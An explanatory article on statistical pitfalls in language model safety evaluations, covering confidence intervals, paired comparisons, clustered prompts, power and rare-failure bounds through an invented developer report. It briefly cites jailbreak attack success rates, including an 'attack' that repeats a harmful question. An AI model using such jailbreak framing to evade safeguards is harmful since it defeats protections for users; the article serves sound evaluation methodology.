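# Common statistical errors in language model safety evaluations and how to catch them

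## What a safety evaluation measures and where chance enters

A safety evaluation tests a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, for harmful behaviour or dangerous ability. The tester gives the model a set of items (questions, prompts or tasks), grades each answer, usually as yes or no, and reports a rate or a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models, and found that 79% relied mainly or only on a simple proportion, such as the share of harmful answers or of successful attacks.

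Refusal tests are the simplest kind of safety evaluation. The tester sends harmful requests as a user might type them and measures the share that the model carries out, called the compliance rate. A lower rate is better, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so careful testers also include harmless requests that sound harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of a user who asks how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

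Attack tests wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, which is text written to get around the model's safety training. They yield an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of targets on which the attack gets the model to misbehave. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who meant harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the organisation SecureBio, asks models to find faults in laboratory protocols, and testers can compare a model's score with those of human experts. A high score on this test is a cause for concern. Agent tests give the model tools and check both what it writes and what it does with them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safety in text does not carry over to tool calls.

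Companies and public bodies rely on safety evaluations. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety policies for their most capable models when METR, an organisation that tests such models, released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies METR studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and commit the company to evaluating whether a model is getting close to one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the Generative AI Profile from the US standards agency NIST and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treat evaluations as a primary way to analyse a system's properties.

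### An invented report

An invented example makes the statistical errors in such numbers easier to see. A developer tests an old model and a new model on the same 200 harmful prompts. The old model complies with 20 of them (10%) and the new one with 12 (6%). Because 6% is 40% less than 10%, the developer announces that the new model is "40% safer". The small print of the developer's report contains the following.

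| Detail | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Wrote 40 scenarios in 5 wordings each, 200 prompts in all |
| Runs | Sent each prompt once to each model |
| Grading | Used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers |
| Categories | Split the prompts into 20 categories of harm |
| Age of the test | Published the prompts two years ago |
| Choice of model | Reported the best of 8 checkpoints (saved states of the new model from its training) |

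Most of this is ordinary practice and none of it is dishonest, but the headline depends on a difference of eight answers. If the new model had complied with four more prompts, the developer would be announcing "20% safer".

### Random variation and bias

Chance affects those eight answers in several ways. The 200 prompts are a sample of all the harmful requests people might type, and a different 200 could have given a different count. The answers are also samples. Most systems pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a set of instructions the next. Training involves random choices too, fixed by a number called the seed, and repeating the training with another seed would produce a somewhat different model. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists hardware that does not compute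 exactly the same thing twice and random events in an agent's environment as sources of chance.

Errors of this kind raise the count about as often as they lower it, so they tend to average out. Using four times as many prompts roughly halves the noise from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, but only if the new prompts cover new scenarios. Five wordings of one scenario form a cluster whose results tend to agree, so the fifth wording adds much less information than a new scenario would. Extra prompts don't reduce the uncertainty from the training seed, because even a million of them would measure only how this one model behaves, not how a model from the next training run would.

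Bias shifts the result in the same direction every time, so a larger test does not reduce it. Suppose the LLM judge misses one in four of the answers in which a model complies. A model that actually complies with 10% of prompts will then score about 7.5%, whether the developer uses 200 prompts or 20,000. The larger test only gives a narrower range around the wrong number. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, has a similar effect. After two years in public, the prompts may well be in the new model's training data, and the model could have learnt to refuse those prompts in particular. Testing more prompts from the same published set would not reveal this.

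The bias can be far larger than the noise. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an "attack" that simply asks the same harmful question several times. Its measured success rate was 100% when the grading procedure looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers. Adding more questions would not close that gap. A faulty judge can also rank two models wrongly if it makes more errors on one than on the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which the judge's error rate differs between systems and distorts the comparison.

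Differences in test settings can cause the same problem when results are compared. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a well-known automated attack, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a researcher might choose in good faith. They varied details that papers often leave unclear, such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) and fell to 47% without one.

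Question format also affects scores. OpenAI reported 59% on the virology test for both o3 and the earlier o1, using a multiple-choice version with one correct option. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that SecureBio later ran both models on its harder recommended version, which requires selecting every correct option, and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The easier version may have left too little room above o1's score to show the improvement.

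### Four terms

*Standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would average to over many repetitions. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The estimated success rate is 50% and its standard error is about 4 percentage points, so another draw of 150 prompts could easily have given 46% or 54%.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the same 75 out of 150, it runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The true value here is the rate that the same procedure, with the same judge, would give on an endless supply of similar prompts. If the judge is biased, the interval estimates the biased rate.

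A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose two models behave differently on only ten prompts, and the new model is the one that refuses on nine of them. If neither model were safer, each of the ten would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.02. People often misread it as the probability that the models are equally safe.

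A *false positive* is a finding of a difference where none exists. Many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If a tester compared a model with an identical copy of itself a hundred times, with fresh prompts each time, they should therefore expect about five false positives.

### How common the errors are

Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluations are too noisy to support many of the comparisons researchers draw from them. They find problems at each stage, from choosing prompts to running the attack to grading the responses. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and some researchers test on a subset of as few as 40, often without documenting how they chose it. (At 40 items, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 8 percentage points.) They write that reporting the uncertainty is "rarely done". They name a 2024 paper by Guan and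 colleagues as one of the exceptions, and calculate that its key results would have been inconclusive at the usual 5% level if the team had used only public test sets.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that there are fair reasons to run small experiments. Attacks take a lot of compute (with its standard settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for a single prompt), and a small, noisy experiment can still show that an idea works. But they argue that small experiments save less compute than they appear to, because every later team has to rerun the older methods on the same nonstandard subset to get a fair comparison. These reasons can also justify a small first trial of a new attack, but they do little to support a developer's claim that one model is safer than another.

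*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available count of how often benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team ran a keyword search on 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (from 2020 for the language conferences), which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of the 445, 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and any such estimate or test counted.

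Sampling error matters less for the 16% figure than mistakes in reading the papers, because the team aimed to cover all the eligible papers at those conferences. Most papers had a single main reviewer. For a random 46, two reviewers worked independently, and they agreed 68.1% of the time across 30 questions. Their mean kappa was 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 95% on whether a benchmark was publicly available to 32% on how closely its tasks resembled real use. The published agreement figures leave out the question about statistics, but a second person did sort the reviewers' notes on that question into standard categories, and the original reviewer checked the result. Even if the 16% is off by several points, a reader who opens a benchmark paper should expect to find no error bars.

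It is less certain whether the same holds for safety work. Only 8.1% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed were about alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, and the review left out tests that companies release without peer review. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have counted what share of safety papers, or of laboratories' own safety reports, give a confidence interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, still cites the 16% figure.

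Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks comes nearest to counting how many report confidence intervals. It found that 94% acknowledged some source of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks typically report single figures without confidence intervals, such as AIR-Bench 2024's 89% refusal rate, but they do not count how many do so. They also ask readers to treat their counts as indicative. Their sample was not random, because they kept adding benchmarks until new ones stopped showing new patterns. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) worked alone to code ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in earnest. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though with only ten papers this is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%. Navaie does not count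 how many papers reported confidence intervals either.

The evidence on companies is thinner still. Developers publish system cards, technical reports that describe a model's abilities, safety testing and limits. Reed and colleagues checked three from spring 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. All three cards included a version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind's, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave labelled confidence intervals. It left out the scores of human experts, which the cards for o3 and Claude Opus 4 supplied. Three cards on one kind of risk cannot represent the industry, especially since they were chosen from companies already among the most open. Outsiders often cannot rerun the tests to fill in what is missing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of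 the strongest benchmark results in that card depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, and that this practice was common across the industry.

*Mind the GAP*, the agent study, reports its results well. It gives exact confidence intervals, corrects for its 18 planned comparisons, and states the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting. With about 252 results per model in each condition, that was 10 to 13 percentage points. By comparison, the developer in the invented report claims a difference of 4 points from 200 prompts.

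## Putting a confidence interval on the score and on the difference

The developer in the invented report gave two compliance rates, 10% and 6%, without confidence intervals. A reviewer can calculate an interval for each rate from the report alone, using the number of prompts the model received and the number it complied with. But the headline is about the difference between the models, and a good interval for that difference depends on which prompts each model complied with.

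### From a printed count to an interval

If a model complies with a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The new model's standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/200), or about 1.7 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its centre. Here the interval is 2.7% to 9.3%.

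The textbook interval is unreliable when the compliance rate is close to zero, which is where developers hope it will be. If a model refuses every prompt, p and its standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the model never complies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make this objection in *Position*. They also show that on small tests the interval contains the true value less often than it should, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

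The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at that true rate and not at the observed one. Solving for the two end points gives the formula printed in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026):

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

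For 12 out of 200, the part before the ± is 0.0696, the part after it is 0.0343 and the divisor is 1.019, so the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. The upper end is correct because, if the true rate were 10.2%, the standard error would be 2.14 points and the observed 6% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. The old model's 20 out of 200 gives an interval of 6.6% to 14.9%.

The Wilson interval also gives a sensible range for a perfect score. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of how models give advice, uses it for each model's failure rate on each family of questions. DeepSeek-V3 had no failures in 65 trials on one family, but the upper limit is still 5.6%. On another family, the same model failed 8 of 35 trials, for an interval of 12.1% to 39.0%. The paper warns readers to use rates from samples that small only for ranking.

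Some reports give a percentage and the number of prompts but not the number of compliant answers. Multiplying the two recovers that number and can reveal an inconsistency in the report. For example, a rate of 6.2% on 200 prompts would mean 12.4 compliant answers, which is impossible. The developer may have dropped some prompts (12 out of 194 is 6.2%) or averaged several runs, and the reviewer should ask which.

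ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applies this method to a well-known paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested 25 models on 100 school mathematics questions and on 50 new versions of the set with the names and numbers changed. They treated the spread of scores across versions, and a general drop from the original, as signs that models do not reason formally. They reported counts but no intervals, so the post calculated the intervals. Llama3-8B-instruct got 74 of the original 100 questions right, which gives a Wilson interval of 65% to 82%. Its scores on the new versions ran from about 69% to 81%, all inside that interval. When the post tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference between the old and new questions, three did significantly worse on the new ones and one did significantly better. Taking the models together,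 the post found weak evidence of a decline. Further analysis would have required results for each question, which the paper had not published.

### The difference between two models

If a reviewer has only two independent rates, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here the standard errors are 2.12 points for the old model and 1.68 for the new one, so the standard error of the difference is 2.71 points. The 4-point gap therefore has a 95% interval of about −1.3 to 9.3 points. This interval extends below zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement or with the new model being slightly worse.

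But this calculation ignores that both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model to resist and most are easy, so a sample that happens to contain more hard prompts shifts both scores in the same direction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends working with the difference between the models on each prompt instead. Suppose the developer shares the following item-level data.

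| | New model complied | New model refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model complied | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Old model refused | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Score each prompt +1 if only the old model complied, −1 if only the new one did, and 0 if they behaved alike. Write b for the 12 prompts of the first kind and c for the 4 of the second. The average score is (b − c)/n, or 0.04, which is the 4-point gap again. The average of the squared scores is (b + c)/n, or 0.08, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the standard error of the gap is

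√([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n) = √((0.08 − 0.0016)/200) = 0.0198

The standard error falls from 2.71 points to 1.98 because the 184 prompts on which the models agreed add no noise to the comparison. The interval becomes about 0.1 to 7.9 points. Miller's version divides by n − 1 at one step, which doesn't change these rounded figures.

Miller gives an equivalent formula for reports that include a correlation but no item-level data. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. The correlation in the table is 0.48. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that correlations between frontier models on popular tests are usually between 0.3 and 0.7. If the two models have similar standard errors, a correlation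 of 0.3 makes the standard error of the difference 16% smaller than it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.7 makes it 45% smaller.

Pairing does not always change whether a difference is statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 model pairs passed the uncorrected 5% test either way.

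With only the totals, a reviewer can still bound the paired interval. The new model failed 12 prompts, so the two models can share anywhere from 0 to 12 failures. If they share all 12, the paired interval is 1.3 to 6.7 points, a fairly clear improvement. If they share none, it is −1.5 to 9.5. The interval excludes zero only if they share at least eight, and in this example they share exactly eight. A developer who reports only the totals leaves out this count, so readers can't tell whether the interval excludes zero.

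The headline "40% safer" is a ratio, so it needs its own confidence interval. The standard error of the log ratio of two paired rates is approximately √((b + c)/(20 × 12)) = 0.258, where 20 and 12 are the models' total failures. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 64% for the reduction.

### Error bars on a chart

Most readers see only two bars with whiskers, not these calculations, and check whether the whiskers overlap. That check can lead them to miss a real difference or to infer one that the data don't support.

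Many charts have whiskers of one standard error, which make the estimates look more precise than they are. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* notes that one standard error either side of a mean is a 68% confidence interval in a large sample, but only a 58% interval with three observations. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, shows a chart on which GPT-5.5 seems the clear winner because its whisker doesn't overlap the others. When Arawjo redraws the whiskers as 95% intervals, they overlap.

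Arawjo finds the practice common among AI developers, when they show whiskers at all. Google DeepMind reported one system's accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, labels its whiskers only as a "range". Anthropic described one set as bootstrap sampling within problems but didn't state whether the whiskers showed standard errors or intervals, or at what confidence level. The only report Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals was METR's, on how long a task models can complete. This is one researcher's impression, not a survey, but a reviewer can check in seconds whether a chart's caption identifies what the whiskers show, and ask if it doesn't.

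Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once the estimates are about 2.8 standard errors apart (1.96 × √2). *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* rounds this to three as a rule for reading charts. Error bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the estimates are 2 standard errors apart, so between 2 and 2.8 they show a gap even though the difference is not significant. Drawing 95% intervals avoids these false gaps, but the intervals stop overlapping only at 3.9, so between 2.8 and 3.9 they overlap even though the difference is significant.

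Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the intervals are 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, and the test for a difference gives p = 0.03. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists took two methods with overlapping error bars to be equivalent when they differed significantly.

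Separate error bars for the two models in the invented report could mislead a reader in either direction. Bars of one standard error would run from 7.9% to 12.1% for the old model and from 4.3% to 7.7% for the new one. These don't overlap, although the unpaired interval for the difference includes zero. The 95% Wilson intervals, 6.6% to 14.9% and 3.5% to 10.2%, overlap widely, although the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Neither chart contains the information about shared prompts, so readers can't recover it from the error bars. A developer who wants to show a comparison should plot the difference with its own interval.

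### A result that depends on the test

A paired interval starting at 0.1 only just excludes zero, so a reviewer may also want a p-value. The usual choice for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, 16 in this case. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.077. This is the p-value from the exact version of the test, and it is above the usual 5% threshold, so by this test the difference is not statistically significant.

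The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split, plus all the probability of the more extreme ones. A split of exactly 12 to 4 in the new model's favour has a probability of 0.028, and so does the same split against it. Counting half of each lowers the p-value from 0.077 to 0.049, so the improvement is now significant at the same 0.05 threshold.

There is a good case for mid-p. Sixteen coin tosses can produce only a few different splits, and the closest one that is significant at the 5% level, 13 to 3, has an exact p-value of 0.021. A tester who uses the exact test at the 5% level is therefore working at the 2.1% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and association between the pairs, with 10 to 100 pairs each. The exact test's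 rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate stayed below 5% in every case, though this isn't mathematically guaranteed. They advise against using the exact test in any situation.

They also show that the choice of test affects published work. In one study of 161 myeloma patients before and after treatment, the exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035. Not all software for language models follows their advice. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, so it would give the developer p = 0.077.

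A reviewer should first check whether the developer named a test before seeing the results. If so, that test's p-value is the one to report. If not, the reviewer should ask for both p-values and treat the result as borderline. Greenland and colleagues object to treating 0.05 as a dividing line at all, and point out that calling a p-value of exactly 0.05 "significant" groups a borderline result with far stronger ones. The result here is also sensitive to small changes in the data, since the mid-p value would have been 0.096 if the new model had complied with one more prompt that the old one refused.

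Better methods don't eliminate borderline results. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, the p-value cut-off after correcting for 15 comparisons was 0.0033. The difference between one pair of models met that cut-off on a paired test, but a statistical model that also accounted for the questions' subjects gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above it. When two defensible methods disagree like this, it is fair to report "weak evidence of an improvement" but not "40% safer".

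### Prompts that come in clusters

The 200 prompts are 40 clusters, each containing five wordings of one scenario, so they hold less information than 200 separate scenarios would. All the calculations so far leave this out, because they treat the prompts as independent draws.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose each result has variance v, and any two results from the same cluster have correlation r, where 0 means that they agree no more than results from different clusters and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the sum of m results is then m × v from the results themselves, plus m(m − 1) × r × v from the pairs. Dividing by the m × v that independent results would give leaves

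design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With five wordings per scenario and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 200 prompts give as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. The paired standard error therefore rises from 1.98 to 2.80 points, and the interval for the gap widens to about −1.5 to 9.5. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

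| Correlation within a scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 172 | −0.2 to 8.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 100 | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| 0.74 | 3.96 | 51 | −3.7 to 11.7 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 40 | −4.7 to 12.7 |

Any correlation above about 0.015 brings zero inside the interval. The choice between the exact and mid-p tests then hardly matters, since both assume independent prompts. A design effect of 2 also widens the range for the headline, so "40% safer" could mean anything from 71% fewer compliant answers to 23% more.

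The values 0.04 and 0.74 in the table come from real tests reported in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). The correlation was 0.74 between variants of one template when a small mathematics model answered questions generated from templates. It was typically about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository, in the public results of 129 systems. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems as 10 variants each of 10 templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 when all 100 came from different templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore this clustering, covered the true score only about half the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect, with the correlation estimated from other questions, raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs.

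Rewordings of one harmful request probably resemble template variants more than tasks from one repository, but this is a guess because Qiu did not study refusals. Qiu's correlations also describe single models' scores. A paired comparison needs the correlation between the differences in the two models' scores, which could be lower because difficulty shared by both models cancels out.

With item-level data, a reviewer can calculate the standard error of the difference without guessing. Miller's clustered formula subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference and adds up the results within each scenario. It then squares the 40 totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. When all the clusters are the same size, a reviewer can get practically the same answer in a spreadsheet by averaging the five differences in each scenario and calculating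 the ordinary standard error of the 40 averages.

The correction is often large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times as large as the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in several languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. DROP's 9,622 questions thus gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for reading comprehension in its Llama 3 report are probably too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* used a different correction, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole clusters at random and measures how much the result varies. For single models, its intervals were a median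 of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

These corrections need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's tests, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. With two code repositories the figure was 53%, and with one it was zero, because a single cluster gives no information about how clusters differ. Forty scenarios should be enough to avoid the most severe undercoverage, but a safety test built from three or four long scenarios would have too few, however many prompts it contained.

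### What the prompts are a sample of

Miller's framework treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items (a "super-population"), an assumption that suits some safety tests poorly. The interval describes the average score over that population, and the standard error covers both the choice of items and random variation in the answers.

Developers write the harmful prompts for an evaluation or collect ones that have caused trouble before. They don't draw them at random, since no list exists of all the harmful requests people might type. Greenland and colleagues observe that every standard test and interval assumes random selection of some kind, which is easy to write down and hard to achieve. One could conclude that an interval on a hand-picked set means nothing.

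*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider universe of similar items. Because benchmark accuracy concerns only the fixed set, the choice of items adds no uncertainty. Its interval is therefore narrower, reflecting only the randomness of the model's answers. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

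The developer could therefore make the narrower claim that the new model complies less often on these 200 prompts. To support it, the developer would have to send each prompt several times, since one answer per prompt does not show how much the answers vary. The narrower claim would also be much less interesting than "40% safer", which is about requests that people will make in future and so needs the wider interval.

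The objection to hand-picked prompts weakens the developer's case for that wider claim. The clustered interval describes what would happen if the same people wrote another 40 scenarios in the same way, which is about the most favorable assumption available to the developer. Here the improvement could vanish even under that assumption, so the claim fails however representative the prompts are. If the interval had excluded zero, the developer would still have had to argue that the prompts resemble real requests, which no formula can establish.

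The choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. Suppose the developer built the test from prompts that the old model failed in an earlier trial, and reused the old model's answers from that trial. Some of those failures would have happened by chance, since each was based on a single answer. Even a new model identical to the old one would not repeat all of them, so it would look better.

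## Checking that there are enough test items

The most reassuring result a safety evaluation can give is no failures at all, and the smaller the test, the easier that result is to get. Suppose a model complies with a share p of harmful requests in the long run. The probability that it refuses n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees such a clean run can rule out every p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

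p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean trials the bound is 2.95%, so "0 of 100" is compatible with a model that complies with almost 3% of harmful requests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for n clean trials is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the true rate | Harmful answers per million such requests, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
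| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

(The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7% for 0 of 100, because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.)

Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. If the developer in the invented report had seen no failures on 200 prompts, but the five wordings of each scenario always gave the same result, the test would have only 40 independent trials and the bound would be 7.2%. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. A model also has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000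 trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict behaviour at deployment scale by extrapolating from the smaller set. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refused once may still have a 0.1% chance of producing harmful instructions, and a tester who records only the refusal would miss this.

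The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, was too low 72% of the time.

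Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for a risk that nobody has observed. But the forecast assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, which would no longer be true if a new jailbreak spread after release. It also assumes that the line, which is fitted to only ten points, continues beyond the data.

Other methods need fewer samples. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each answer to correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's distribution unchanged and repeatedly shifts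 sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure.

A zero from one of these methods is weaker evidence that failures are rare than a zero from 30,000 plain trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that in the rarest cases such estimators can collapse to zero or be systematically biased. A reviewer should ask whether the developer checked the estimator against brute-force sampling on failures common enough to count directly.

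### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and work out how many items they need for that before they start.

Suppose the true compliance rates are 10% and 6%, and the developer sends n independent prompts to each model, with different prompts for each. The standard error of the gap is

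√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94)/n) = √(0.1464/n)

The developer will call the gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell-shaped curve, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.04 equal to 2.80 × √(0.1464/n) and solving for n gives

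n = 2.80² × 0.1464/0.04² ≈ 720 prompts per model

Smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect. Telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 prompts per model.

With 200 prompts per model, an evaluation has only 32% power to distinguish true rates of 10% and 6%. Any significant improvement would also overstate the true gap of 4 points, because the standard error is 2.71 points and only an observed gap of at least 5.3 points would be significant.

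Pairing helps if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the invented report, the models disagreed on 8% of prompts, and the variance of the difference on each prompt was 0.0784. Using that instead of 0.1464 reduces the requirement to about 385 prompts, each sent to both models. If the new model failed only on prompts that the old one also failed, 190 would be enough, and if the two never failed on the same prompt, the developer would need about 780. A design effect of 2 from the repeated wordings would double any of these prompt counts. Even without that design effect, the paired comparison on 200 prompts had a power of 52%, so the developer had about an even chance of missing a real improvement of 4 points.

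### When "no significant difference" is the safety claim

Researchers usually have an incentive to run large studies, because small ones are likely to miss the effect they hope to find. A developer who hopes to find no danger has the opposite incentive, because a test with fewer items or participants is more likely to show "no significant difference" even when the model is dangerous.

Trials of uplift show the problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in AI safety research as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists past trials on dangerous weapons, including one with 15 small teams, one with 30 experts and one with 8 participants. All three found no significant uplift or no evidence of it.

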